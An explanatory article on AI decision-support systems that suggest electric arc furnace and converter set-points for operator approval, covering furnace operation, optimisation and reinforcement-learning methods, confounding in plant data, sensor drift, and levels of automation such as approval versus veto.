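# Super-operator systems in steelmaking: AI-suggested furnace settings and human approval

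## What is a super-operator system, and what does a furnace operator control?

A super-operator system is AI software that suggests settings for a steelmaking furnace and leaves a person to accept or reject each suggestion. It learns from the records of many past heats or works from a model of the furnace. A heat is one batch of steel, from charging the furnace to pouring out the liquid metal. The software usually suggests a set-point, which is a target value for a control system to hold, such as 60 megawatts of electrical power or a given flow of oxygen.

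Suppose a message appears on a control-room screen 25 minutes into a heat. It suggests lowering the power from 70 to 60 megawatts for five minutes because the furnace wall is warming faster than usual for this point. The approver, who is the operator or supervisor on shift, can accept the suggestion, which sends the 60-megawatt setting to the control system, or edit it and send another figure, perhaps 65. Rejecting the suggestion leaves the power at 70. Letting it expire does too, but then the log doesn't show whether the approver disagreed, was busy or never saw the message.

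*The Development of Simulation and Optimisation Tools with an Intuitive User Interface* (2024) presents a working tool from the University of Ljubljana that has sliders where the illustration has an accept button. The tool was trained on data from more than two thousand heats at the SIJ Acroni steelworks in Slovenia. The operator enters the weight of scrap in each load, the oxygen and carbon they expect to use and the steel temperature they want at the end. The tool returns a power schedule, with estimates of melting time and electricity use, and the operator decides whether to follow it.

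"Super-operator" is a descriptive label, not a standard industry term. The EU-funded iSteel-Expert project installed an AI system of roughly this kind at the Pittini Group's SiderPotenza plant in Italy. Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *Artificial Intelligence in Steelmaking* (2026) calls it a "virtual expert assistance system". Much of what the school describes is monitoring, such as cameras that detect people near the furnace when nobody should be there. Suppliers use other names, including the "digital Assistants" of Primetals Technologies' *Digital Assistants for Steel Production* and the "Augmented Operator" of ABB's *smooth operation*. Some of these products suggest set-points and others mainly raise alarms, so a product's name is a poor guide to what the operator has to approve.

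### One heat in an electric arc furnace

An electric arc furnace (EAF) melts scrap or reduced iron (ore that has lost most of its oxygen) with electric arcs, helped by burners and injected oxygen and carbon. EAFs make about 70% of American steel and roughly 30% of the world's, according to *Optimization of Electric Arc Furnace Melting* (Okosun, 2026).

The heat begins with charging. In most plants the roof swings aside and a crane drops in a basket of scrap. Loose scrap takes up far more room than the liquid it becomes, so the crew often adds a second or third basket once the first has melted. Other plants feed scrap in continuously. The European Commission's *Enhanced EAF steelmaking through continuous charging, scrap preheating and electromagnetic stirring* reports more than 80 installations of one such process by 2025.

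Graphite electrodes, three in the usual alternating-current furnace, then come down through the roof and melt the scrap with arcs at 4,000 to 6,000 kelvin. At first the arcs bore into the pile, and the surrounding scrap shields the walls. The pile then slumps and shifts, which can short-circuit an arc or put it out. Melting draws the most power in the cycle. *Electric Arc Furnaces Scheduling under Electricity Price Volatility with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a whole heat with two power levels, high for melting and low for everything else.

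Nobody can see clearly into the furnace, so the end of melting is itself an estimate. Yun, Sin and Kwak (2017), in *An Impedance control approch of Ultra High Power Electric Arc Furnace*, fitted a simple formula to dozens of heats in a 40-tonne furnace:

p = 0.00005162 × W − 0.0008641 × T

Here W is the electrical energy supplied so far, in kilowatt-hours, and T is the number of minutes the power has been off. Melting is over when p reaches 1. By this formula, melting takes about 19,400 kilowatt-hours without interruption, and each minute with the power off adds about 17 kilowatt-hours.

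In the refining phase, the crew brings the liquid steel to the right composition and temperature. They blow in oxygen to burn out carbon, and they add lime to bind impurities into the slag, a layer of molten oxides floating on the steel. To check the temperature, they have to stop and insert a probe, which takes time and loses heat. As a result, according to *The Development of Simulation and Optimisation Tools*, operators often heat the steel for longer than necessary. ABB's *Measuring the melt* describes an early attempt to infer the temperature from how much the furnace's cooling water warms up. Finally, the crew taps the furnace, running the steel out into a ladle, and the cycle starts again.

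### What the operator can set, and what a bad setting damages

Two settings control the electrical power. The first is the transformer tap, a switch position that fixes the voltage. The 40-tonne furnace described by Yun and colleagues has 17 taps covering 180 to 540 volts. The second is a target for either the arc current or the impedance, which here means the ratio of voltage to current. The control system meets that target by raising or lowering the electrodes, since a shorter arc carries more current.

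High voltage and a long arc deliver a lot of power, and early in the heat the scrap absorbs it. Twenty minutes later, with the scrap gone, the same arc radiates onto bare walls, wears away the heat-resistant brick lining, and can burn through the water-cooled panels above it. High current consumes the electrodes faster. An electrode can also snap if scrap falls against it or if it comes down on something that does not conduct. Too little power is safer for the equipment but wasteful, because the heat takes longer and the furnace keeps losing energy.

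Burner gas matters most at the start. Burners mix natural gas with oxygen and aim the flame at cold spots that the arcs do not reach. Once the scrap in front of a burner has melted, much of the flame's heat escapes through the exhaust. A flame that strikes a dense lump of scrap can bounce back onto the wall panels, and gas that burns incompletely can ignite in the exhaust ducts.

Injected oxygen cuts through scrap, burns out carbon and releases heat. Too much oxygen also burns the iron, which is lost to the slag as iron oxide, and damages the furnace lining. ABB's *Outokumpu improves steel yield* reports that the most critical lining damage occurs at the slag line, where the slag meets the wall. It links that damage to overheated steel, high tapping temperatures, iron oxide in the slag and oxygen in the steel. ABB uses this to promote a stirrer it sells, but the mechanism is ordinary furnace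 chemistry. Too little oxygen leaves the steel with more carbon than the customer ordered.

Carbon blown into the slag turns some of the iron oxide formed by the injected oxygen back into iron. The reaction also releases bubbles of carbon monoxide, which make the slag foam up around the arcs. Good foam lets the operator run long, powerful arcs without overheating the furnace walls. The foam collapses if there is too little carbon, but too much wastes material, can push the steel's carbon content off target, and sends more carbon monoxide into the exhaust.

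Most of the danger to people arises in these same ways. A burned-through panel leaks water, and if liquid steel traps that water, it flashes into steam and can throw metal and slag out of the furnace. A sudden reaction between carbon and oxygen in the bath can have a similar effect. Raising the power by 10 megawatts may therefore affect safety as well as the electricity bill. An operator can't judge such a suggestion from the number alone, because it also depends on the foam, the remaining scrap and the state of the panels.

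How much each setting matters also varies from plant to plant. The Ljubljana researchers put the split between electrical and chemical energy at about 80 to 20. In their simulation, a 10% cut in transformer power reduced total energy input far more than a 10% cut in oxygen and carbon. Narottam Behera of the Emirati steelmaker EMSTEEL reports 442 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 326 of chemical energy per tonne for its furnace, a split of 57.5% to 42.5%. A mistake with oxygen or carbon matters much more at a furnace like that. Only about half of the total energy stays in the steel, while 29% leaves with the exhaust gas and about 11% through the shell, the roof and the taphole area. Savings from better settings have to come largely from those losses.

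### Converters and blast furnaces

A converter turns liquid iron into steel by blowing oxygen into it. The carbon and other impurities supply heat as they burn, so the converter needs no electric arcs. Operators mainly control the oxygen flow and the height of the oxygen lance, and small changes to either one affect the steel's final carbon content. Blowing for too long burns iron and overheats the steel, and a badly placed lance can make slag spill out of the vessel. Operators traditionally judged when to stop blowing by the colour of the flame and the sound, according to Wallstreetcn's *工厂一线，大模型开始接老师傅的班了*. At Yongyang, a special-steel maker in the Chinese province of Hebei, a model trained on 200,000 heats (batches of steel) now proposes settings before each heat begins.

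The blast furnace runs continuously, making the liquid iron that converters use. Operators adjust the hot air blast, the injected fuel and the layering of ore and coke, then wait hours for the full effect, which makes forecasts valuable. Zhu (2026), in *活力中国调研行｜AI助力炼钢提“智”增“绿*, reports that a system at Nanjing Steel uses more than a thousand sensors to predict the temperature trend two hours ahead, with accuracy above 90%. The idea of computer advice for furnace operators is much older than today's models. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a project for an expert system that would flag unstable furnace conditions and advise on how to correct them.

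### The layers of control

The fastest layer consists of automatic regulators, which run on industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. In an arc furnace, the most important regulator moves the electrodes. It continually measures current and voltage, compares them with the set-point and raises or lowers the electrodes, with no human involvement. It has to be fast because nobody could keep up with the swings in current by hand. Yun and colleagues compared three regulators on their furnace, whose limit is 30,000 amperes, and even under the steadiest of them the arc current during melting had a standard deviation of 3,400 amperes.

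Process models, which engineers call Level 2, sit above the regulators. They track the progress of the heat and supply set-points for the next stage, for example a lower voltage once most of the scrap is liquid. This automation long predates the current wave of AI. *AO Operator Assistant / Q3 Quality, Quantity, Quickness* (Ometto, 2013), a paper from the equipment supplier Danieli, describes furnaces that already followed a programme to change the electrical and chemical energy input in steps as melting advanced. The operator chooses the programme, departs from it when the heat goes badly, and decides when to add a basket of scrap, measure the temperature or tap the furnace.

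A super-operator system normally works at the level of the process models. Behera's diagram of the EMSTEEL design places the AI model beside a block for the logic controllers and Level 2, with oxygen, carbon and lime among its variables, but does not show whether a person approves the result. Kleimt, Krieger and colleagues built a system for Sidenor's furnace in Basauri, Spain, that monitors the heat in real time and optimises set-points to support the operator's decisions (*Model-Based Decision Support System for Electric Arc Furnace (EAF) Online Monitoring*, 2023). In both cases, the AI changes the target and the regulator adjusts the electrodes to match it within seconds, so the AI does not need to steer them directly.

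An interlock is an automatic safeguard, separate from this chain, that blocks or stops an unsafe action regardless of input from the operator or the AI. For example, it might keep the power off while the roof is open, or cut it when cooling water stops flowing. The separation matters because a safeguard inside the ordinary control software can fail along with that software. In the modern control desks that Ometto describes, nearly everything runs through screens, but an emergency shutdown sometimes has its own wiring.

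The electrode controller of Yun and colleagues has protective logic that slowly lifts an electrode if its current rises above 1.25 times the set-point. If the excess lasts a second, or the current reaches 1.5 times the set-point, the controller lifts the electrode quickly, and if the excess continues for two seconds, it raises all three electrodes at full speed. This logic takes priority over normal regulation, but it is part of the same control algorithm, so it is not an interlock in the strict sense. Because its limits are multiples of the set-point, it would not detect a set-point that should never have been approved. Raising the set-point from 20,000 to 24,000 amperes, for example, raises the threshold for the first lift from 25,000 to 30,000.

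Even a well-designed interlock permits a wide range of bad settings. For example, running a furnace ten megawatts too high for five minutes may not trip an interlock but may still shorten the lining's life. For settings in this range, the person who approves them is often the last check.

### Advisory mode and closed-loop control

In advisory mode, the AI suggests a set-point and nothing changes until a person acts. The Finnish stainless-steel maker Outokumpu says the machine-learning model at its Tornio plant recommends actions to an operator but does not trigger them. When something looks abnormal, Nanjing Steel's control centre similarly gives a warning and guidance for manual intervention.

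In closed-loop control, the system changes set-points itself, without approval of each change. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that a "fully closed-loop AI smelting system" at Bao Gang United Steel in Inner Mongolia replaced manual judgement with algorithmic control. Some suppliers offer both kinds of system. Primetals sells the assistants mentioned above, which give operators recommendations, and "Expert systems" that automate parts of the process, which it markets under the heading *Closed-Loop Plant Operation*.

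The terms here describe who changes the target. They can mislead, because every arc furnace with an electrode regulator already contains a closed loop in the ordinary engineering sense, in which the regulator takes a measurement, compares it with the target and corrects the difference by itself. A plant can mix the two modes, for example by leaving carbon injection to the software while a person approves every change in power.

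Advisory mode also does not guarantee that the operator exercises much judgement. Ometto describes Danieli's Operator Assistant as a system that informs users of the actions to carry out, and welcomes this as the end of the operator who knows what to do and when. An operator using such a system still presses the button, but the design no longer relies on them to know whether they should.

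## How does the system work out a power or gas setting?

Throughout the heat, a typical super-operator system repeatedly reads the sensors, estimates the state of the steel, and predicts what each candidate setting would do. Each time, it picks the cheapest candidate that stays within the plant's limits and sends it to the approver.

### From sensor readings to the state of the bath

Furnace data come from separate sources that do not share a clock. The tool in *The Development of Simulation and Optimisation Tools with an Intuitive User Interface* collects data on transformer power, oxygen, carbon and scrap weight through several connectors, aligns the records in time, and screens out invalid values before any model uses them.

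Unreliable records are hard to screen out. *A Novel Approach to Energy Management in Electric Steelworks* (Colla, Dettori and colleagues, 2026) traces many of them to manual entries and sensor faults. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average, but it assumes a bell-shaped distribution. Of the four furnace variables plotted in the paper, only total oxygen and total carbon come close to one. An extreme value may also be the correct record of a rare heat. Deleting such heats lowers the model's average error but leaves it with no data on the conditions in which an operator may most want advice.

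The temperature of the liquid steel is the most important quantity, but it is missing from the data for most of the heat, so the system has to infer it between probe readings. Behera and Hamed, in *AI-Driven Optimization Framework for EAF Operations*, list the lack of continuous bath temperature readings and real-time chemistry data for the reduced iron among the problems at EMSTEEL's furnace.

One method is to track the energy entering and leaving the furnace. The Sidenor system of Kleimt and colleagues adds up the energy from electricity, burner gas and oxygen, then subtracts the losses to exhaust gas, cooling water and radiation. It calculates the temperature from the difference between this net energy and the energy needed to melt everything in the furnace. *Modeling and Energy Efficiency Analysis of the Steelmaking Process*, by Hernández, Onofri and Engell, uses a more detailed calculation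 with six energy sources, counting the burning of solid metal and of molten metal separately.

Kleimt and colleagues tuned their model on about 250 heats. Its temperature error had a standard deviation of around 25 degrees, which corresponds to only about 1% of the energy passing through the furnace. Some of that scatter occurs because the bath is not equally hot throughout. Two probe readings a minute apart sometimes differed by 20 degrees. The model also uses each new reading to correct its running estimate.

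### Predicting the outcome and searching for a setting

The prediction can come from a physical model, which uses energy and chemistry equations to calculate the effect of each candidate setting, or from a statistical model, which is fitted to the inputs and results of past heats. According to Colla and colleagues, physical models are hard to adapt from one steelworks to another, which has led researchers to use machine learning and, recently, hybrids of the two.

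Engineers can write the search for the best setting as a constrained minimisation. A simple version is:

minimise over u: J(u) = c_E·E(u) + c_O·V(u) + a·[T(x,u) − T\*]² + b·‖u − u₀‖²

subject to: u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max and θ(x,u) ≤ θ_max

- u is the candidate group of settings, here electrical power and oxygen flow, and u₀ is the group now in force.
- x is the estimated state of the furnace, including the bath temperature.
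- J(u) is the total cost that the search tries to make small.
- E(u) and V(u) are the electricity and oxygen used over the period ahead, and c_E and c_O are their prices per unit.
- T(x,u) is the predicted steel temperature at the end of the period, and T\* is the target.
- ‖u − u₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the settings, each scaled to its normal range.
- a and b are weights that engineers choose.
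- u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest settings allowed.
- θ(x,u) is the highest wall-panel temperature predicted during the period, and θ_max is the limit on it.

The last term of J discourages needless changes. Kleimt and colleagues include a penalty of this kind because the suggestions would otherwise fluctuate.

The search can trade off requirements in the cost function against each other, but it must respect the limits. It rejects any setting that breaks θ_max, however much that setting would save, but accepts missing T\* by a few degrees if the savings outweigh the penalty. At Sidenor, the cost function includes the steel's oxygen and phosphorus content and, with a lower weight, the tapping temperature of 1,640 °C. Whoever chooses those weights settles part of the trade-off before the approver sees a suggestion.

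During refining, the Sidenor search looks five minutes ahead in ten-second steps, a compromise between computing time and enough warning for the operator. The options are three oxygen settings, four carbon settings, and six amounts of lime, from 0 to 500 kilograms in steps of 100. If each choice holds for the full five minutes, there are 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

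EMSTEEL's search is much larger. Behera and Hamed trained several kinds of model on nearly 9,000 heats and chose Gaussian process regression, which predicts a new heat's energy use from its similarity to past heats. A genetic algorithm searches for the amounts of oxygen, carbon, lime and dolomitic lime that give the lowest predicted energy use. It starts with 150 candidate recipes, keeps the better ones, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats the process for 500 generations, or about 75,000 evaluations. Electrical power is one of 18 inputs that the search holds fixed, so this version does not suggest a power setting.

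Genetic algorithms often find good answers but aren't guaranteed to find the best one, although the company claims in its slides that its algorithm reaches the global optimum. The search also optimises the model's predictions rather than the furnace's actual performance. A search over thousands of recipes tends to favour those whose energy use the model underestimates, so the winning recipe will usually perform worse in the furnace than predicted.

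### Five extra megawatts for six minutes

For a 100-tonne heat that is running slightly cold, raising the power by 5 megawatts for 6 minutes adds 500 kilowatt-hours (5,000 kW × 0.1 h), or 5 kilowatt-hours per tonne.

Oxygen could replace that electricity. Zhuo, Al-Harbi and Pistorius (2024), in *Feature Engineering to Embed Process Knowledge*, quote a formula by Köhle and co-workers in which each normal cubic metre of lance oxygen (a cubic metre measured at standard temperature and pressure) saves 4.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Replacing 500 kilowatt-hours takes 500 ÷ 4.3, or about 116 cubic metres. In the same formula, each cubic metre of burner gas saves 8 kilowatt-hours, so about 63 cubic metres of gas would replace the same amount of electricity, if there is still cold scrap in front of the burners to absorb the heat.

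This example adds a limit on panel temperature, and all its figures are invented. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and oxygen costs 50 cents per cubic metre, including the cost of the iron it burns. The hottest wall panel is at 70 °C, and the plant's limit is 82 °C. Each extra megawatt held for six minutes warms the panel by 4 °C. For simplicity, the example assumes that the extra oxygen does not warm the panel.

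| Case | Extra power | Extra oxygen | Predicted panel temperature | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panel limit | 5 MW | none | 90 °C | €50 |
| Limit of 82 °C | 3 MW | 47 m³ | 82 °C | €53 |
| Same limit, with a 4-degree safety margin | 2 MW | 70 m³ | 78 °C | €55 |
| Oxygen only | none | 116 m³ | 70 °C | €58 |

Without the panel limit, the search chooses electricity because it is cheaper. With the limit, the search adds only 3 megawatts and makes up the other 200 kilowatt-hours with oxygen. The safety margin, which allows for error in the panel forecast, shifts another megawatt from electricity to oxygen. If the plant also capped the extra oxygen at 30 cubic metres, neither case with a panel limit would have a solution, and the heat would have to take longer.

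The least reliable number in the calculation is 4.3, because it describes average behaviour across heats and may not hold for a particular furnace. *Latest trends in EAF optimization of scrap-based melting process* gives two sets of averages for one plant. In the second set, the plant used 6.1 cubic metres more oxygen and 1.5 cubic metres more fuel gas per tonne, which should save about 38 kilowatt-hours per tonne according to the formula. Electricity use fell by only 16 kilowatt-hours per tonne, from 402 to 386, even though the plant also tapped the steel 11 degrees cooler.

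Zhuo and colleagues studied a plant that charges about 80% reduced iron and found that heats with more injected oxygen used more electricity, probably because the slag foamed poorly. A system that relied on the standard figure there would suggest replacing some power with oxygen, and the furnace could end up needing more of both.

It would also be hard to tell from one heat whether the extra 5 kilowatt-hours per tonne had worked. In Köhle's formula, each additional degree of tapping temperature takes 0.7 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so 5 corresponds to about 7 degrees, well within the 25-degree error of the Sidenor estimate. A plant would need to average over many heats to see the effect.

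### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation avoids the optimiser's need for a predictive model that stays accurate when the settings change. The system looks up past heats with a similar charge and steel grade, keeps the best of them, and suggests the settings their operators used. Every suggestion is therefore one that a crew has already used, which is an advantage when working with liquid steel.

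Imitation needs many comparable heats and a good definition of "best". It also copies lucky heats along with skilful ones. The best model from Zhuo and colleagues left an average scatter of 18.6 kilowatt-hours per tonne unexplained. If that scatter were pure chance and followed a bell curve, the best tenth of heats would come out about 33 kilowatt-hours per tonne better than average even if every operator had used identical settings, so copying those heats would gain nothing. Imitation also cannot suggest anything that operators have not tried, so it preserves whatever habits they share.

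Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The software, usually called an agent, tries an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which action brings the highest reward in each situation. Nobody would let an untrained agent experiment on a full furnace, so most trials take place in a simulator.

Ojeda Roldán, Gassner and colleagues (2022), in *Optimisation of Operator Support Systems through Artificial Intelligence*, built such an agent to suggest oxygen amounts at an Austrian foundry, for heats of roughly 4 tonnes. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a score Q(s,a) for taking action a in state s. After each action, the software updates the score:

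Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest score for any action in that state. The step size α sets how far one result moves the score, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If α is 0.1 and an action's score starts at 0, a first success that earns 10 points and ends the process raises the score to 1.

The state records whether carbon, phosphorus, sulphur, hydrogen and oxygen are at, near or far from their targets, which gives 405 combinations. The agent chooses among 12 oxygen amounts, from 2 to 60 cubic metres. It earns 10 points when all five elements are on target, 0 when only carbon is slightly low, and minus 10 otherwise. It loses another 50 points if carbon falls below 0.1%, so several small blows of oxygen are safer for the agent than one large one.

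After cleaning, the foundry's records contained 173 heats and 204 recorded actions, enough to fill at most about 4% of the table's 405 × 12 = 4,860 entries. The researchers therefore continued the training on 30,000 simulated heats, and the success rate in the simulator rose by 12%. However, an agent trained this way also learns the simulator's errors.

The reward is another weak point, because training does not teach the agent to protect anything the reward leaves out. The foundry's reward accounts for temperature only indirectly, through the oxygen left in the steel. The agent in *Electric Arc Furnaces Scheduling under Electricity Price Volatility with Reinforcement Learning* receives only a price category and the number of steps left in each furnace's cycle. In simulation, it earned about 90% of the profit of an optimiser given exact future prices. That is a good result for deciding when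 to melt, but the agent could not sensibly set a gas flow because it has no information about panels, foam or steel chemistry.

More recent work replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle continuous measurements but needs much more computing. *Smart Manufacturing* (2025) uses one to work out power settings for a steel plant's induction furnace, which heats steel in a series of zones. The paper concentrates on one zone, which runs between 1,140 and 1,275 °C, because training was so demanding.

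Some systems don't use a simulator. *Steelmaking Process Optimised through a Decision Support System* describes an agent for a ladle process at SSAB's Raahe plant that learns only from the plant's historical database. Operators had chosen many of the recorded actions from experience, so the agent can only compare actions they tried, in the situations where they tried them.

### Why past heats mislead

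Operators choose settings to suit the conditions of each heat. Suppose an extra cubic metre of burner gas per tonne saves 8 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne on every heat, but crews add it only when the scrap is wet, and wet scrap adds 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne. In the log, heats with extra gas will have used 12 kilowatt-hours per tonne more than the others. If nobody recorded the moisture, a model trained on that log will predict that extra gas raises electricity use, and the optimiser will suggest cutting it on the heats that need it most.

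Statisticians call the moisture a confounder, because it affects both the setting and the result. Confounding may also explain an odd result from Zhuo and colleagues. In their first regression, each cubic metre of burner gas increased electricity use by about 10 kilowatt-hours, whereas in the standard formula it reduces use by 8. They rejected the result as physically implausible. The effect changed direction after they described the heats by slag volume and total carbon and switched to a non-linear model. They caught the error because they knew that gas should reduce electricity use. An estimate with the right sign but twice the correct size would be much harder to notice.

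*Observational process data analytics using causal inference* (Yang and Bequette, 2022) gives the clearest case from a steel plant, although it concerns clogging rather than furnace power. The paper uses two years of data from a Cleveland-Cliffs plant, with 37 inputs for each sample. Batches with more added scrap clogged the flow channel for liquid steel less often, so the predictions of a model trained to predict clogging seemed to support adding more scrap. Metallurgists expected the opposite, since scrap makes the steel dirtier.

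The explanation was aluminium. The plant adds scrap to cool the steel and aluminium to heat it, so batches with a lot of scrap usually had little aluminium, and aluminium oxide is a main ingredient of the clogs. Once Yang and Bequette included aluminium in the regression, the estimated effect of scrap changed sign. Their correction was:

p(y | do(x₁)) = Σ p(y | x₁, x₂)·p(x₂)

Here y is clogging, x₁ is the amount of scrap, x₂ is the amount of aluminium, and the sum runs over all values of x₂. The left side is the chance of clogging if someone deliberately sets the scrap to x₁, which is what an approver needs to know. An ordinary predictive model instead gives p(y | x₁), the chance of clogging in batches that happened to have that much scrap.

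The correction worked because the plant had recorded the aluminium. If an operator changed the power because of the sound of the arc or the look of the slag, and nobody recorded it, the correction can't adjust for it. Yang and Bequette note that more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem.

Software that searches for causes automatically is not yet dependable. Ziletti (2026) tested eight methods on 1,190 simulated batch plants in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*. Even in a fairly easy test, plain correlation flagged about 18 of 19 candidate variables as relevant. When Ziletti combined several difficulties, such as a faint signal and strong confounding, the best method ranked a true direct cause first in 48% of plants, compared with 13% for a random pick.

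In one of Ziletti's results, however, simulated operator reactions made little difference. Those operators responded to the recorded target, whereas a furnace crew may respond to something no sensor captures. The test was also limited to identifying which variables were causes, but a system that suggests settings must estimate how large each effect is.

The most reliable remedy is a randomised experiment. A steelworks could vary the power at random by a megawatt or two, within a range its engineers consider safe, and compare the resulting heats. Because the changes are random, they do not depend on the operator's reasons for choosing a setting. *Correlation to causality* describes such experiments as the conventional way to establish causes in manufacturing, and proposes combining observational data with process experts' knowledge as a compromise.

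Oracle's *Training a machine learning model on time series telemetry to optimize manufacturing* describes a model for a customer's blast furnace. The model learns from operators' past changes to the hot-air blast, predicts a score that combines furnace pressure and production, and recommends the change with the best predicted score. If operators used to cut the blast when they expected trouble, the model could associate the cut with the trouble. Oracle says only a trial in production can show whether the recommendations work.

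### Drifting sensors and unfamiliar scrap

A small measurement error can outweigh the saving a system is meant to achieve. The plant in *Latest trends in EAF optimization* used 28.7 cubic metres of oxygen per tonne in the first set of averages. If its flow meter drifted by 5%, the error would be about 1.4 cubic metres per tonne, equivalent to roughly 6 kilowatt-hours per tonne by Köhle's formula. That is more than the 5-kilowatt-hour adjustment in the worked example.

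Sensor error also makes it harder to separate causes from coincidences. One of the better methods in Ziletti's benchmark adjusts each variable for the others, and 79% of the variables it selected were true causes. With heavy sensor error, only 47% were, because adjusting for a faulty reading removes only part of the confounding.

Regular probe readings help reveal drift. If the estimated temperature has been 15 degrees above the probe readings for a week, something has changed, though the gap alone does not show whether the cause is a sensor, the scrap or the model. Automatic recalibration can hide the problem by adjusting the model to match a faulty sensor.

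Scrap is a harder problem because its label gives little information about its composition. Sidenor uses 11 grades, and Kleimt and colleagues estimate the composition and melting energy of each from the results of earlier heats. Scrap from demolished buildings and old cars varies most. An average for the grade won't reflect an unusual delivery, but the same group has worked on a check for scrap that differs from its expected quality.

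A plant's data can leave out materials and mixtures that it later uses. In the dataset used by Colla and colleagues, five of the 24 possible furnace inputs were zero in every heat, including light demolition scrap and one type of thick new production scrap. The researchers reasonably dropped these inputs, but the model would have no basis for predicting how those materials melt if the plant started buying them. Another type of scrap ranged from nothing to 56 tonnes, in loads that averaged 75 tonnes. A new mixture of familiar materials can therefore also fall outside the model's training data, even when the amount of each material is within its usual range.

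### What reaches the approver

A useful message gives the proposed setting, the current one, the predicted result of each and the limit that decided the choice. Kleimt and colleagues plot two forecasts of the steel's oxygen content for an example heat, one for the current settings and one for the suggested settings, which shows the expected benefit. In the worked example, the message might read "3 MW more, not 5, because the panel would pass 82 °C". An optimiser can give that reason directly, because the reason is the limit that stopped its search, whereas a Q-learning table shows only that one action scores higher than another.

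The approver needs to know the likely error in the predicted saving, which can differ from the model's typical error. EMSTEEL's model has a typical error of 8.58 kilowatt-hours per tonne, and the company claims a saving of 10, from 420 to 410, though the slides do not make clear whether 410 was measured or predicted. A predicted saving may still be reliable when the typical error is nearly as large, because some errors affect both settings equally. If wet scrap makes the model 15 kilowatt-hours too optimistic about both the old setting and the new one, the error cancels when the system subtracts one from the other. Past records can't directly show the error in the difference, because each heat ran only once, with one set of choices.

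Some models, such as Gaussian process regression, can attach a range to each prediction. The range widens when the recorded inputs differ from those of earlier heats, but not when the difference is in something unrecorded. If moisture isn't recorded, wet scrap with an ordinary weight and grade looks like ordinary scrap in the data, and the system may report high confidence in a bad suggestion.

Explanations have a similar limitation. Zhuo and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts 400 kilowatt-hours per tonne for an average heat, 410 given only that slag volume is high, 404 given only that oxygen use is high, and 420 given both. Adding the slag information first raises the prediction by 10, and adding it second raises it by 16, so slag's share is the average, 13. Oxygen's share is the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. The two shares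 add up to 20, the full difference between 400 and 420.

That can help an approver spot a suggestion based on a wrong scrap weight or a dead sensor. But the 7 describes how the model uses the oxygen figure, and the furnace may respond quite differently if someone turns the oxygen down. A model that has learned a false link between gas and electricity will still produce a consistent explanation of it. The calculation also cannot show whether explanations lead people to approve fewer bad suggestions, which would have to be tested in experiments with people.

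## How does approving a suggestion differ from letting the AI control the furnace?

Plants can also choose arrangements between advisory mode and direct, closed-loop control. Engineers have had a scale for describing these arrangements since the 1970s.

### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Inagaki (2003) gives a simplified version in *Adaptive Automation*. The table applies it to one example, cutting furnace power from 70 to 60 megawatts because a wall panel is warming too fast.

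| Level | What the computer does | The cut from 70 to 60 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator notices the warm panel and works out a new power |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows all the available power levels |
| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen shows 55, 60 and 65 |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows 60, and the operator enters it by hand |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the software sends 60 |
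| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The software sends 60 after 30 seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The power drops to 60 and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The power drops, and the operator has to look up why |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | The power drops, with or without a message |
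| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The power drops, and the operator cannot raise it again |

A super-operator system works at level 4 or 5. The Ljubljana tool is at level 4, and an accept button would move it to level 5. Systems at level 6 and above are closed-loop. An interlock works much like a level 10 system.

A furnace can be highly automated even when an operator decides the power, so a single level of automation is rarely enough to describe it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On an arc furnace with a super-operator system, sensors collect most of the data and a model estimates the bath temperature, both automatically. A person has the final say over the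 power. Once that person accepts 60 megawatts, the regulator moves the electrodes by itself.

Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council reasoned similarly about air traffic control. It favoured heavy automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep most decisions, especially the risky ones.

### Approval and veto

Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, with the same message, the same figure and perhaps a countdown. But if the operator is busy elsewhere for three minutes, the message expires at level 5, which requires approval, and the power stays at 70 megawatts. At level 6, where the operator can only veto the change, the power drops to 60 megawatts when the countdown ends.

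For this cut, the veto is probably the better choice, because too little power wastes energy but too much can burn through a panel. Approval is probably better for an increase from 60 to 70 megawatts, because a veto system could raise the power before anyone had checked the foam. A plant could therefore let power cuts go ahead unless an operator vetoes them, and require approval for increases. This rule is harder to apply to oxygen, because neither raising nor lowering it is clearly safer.

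A system for combat aircraft described by Inagaki is a working example of level 6. It warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot responds firmly, the computer does nothing more. If not, it takes over and pulls up.

Inagaki and two colleagues also compared approval (level 5), veto (level 6) and acting first and informing afterwards (level 7) in a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. Approval was best on neither measure, which counts against it, although the operators were simulated and a steelworks would also care about how often a wrong setting got through.

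A veto gives operators control only if they can use it in time. An operator at the far end of the control room can't respond within a ten-second countdown, so level 6 works the same way as level 7 in practice.

### From the screen to the furnace

A well-designed system puts a time limit on each suggestion because the forecast behind it goes out of date. For example, the message about the 10-megawatt cut might appear 25 minutes into the heat and expire after 90 seconds. Sidenor's search looks five minutes ahead, so an operator who accepted one of its suggestions four minutes late would be relying on a forecast with one minute left.

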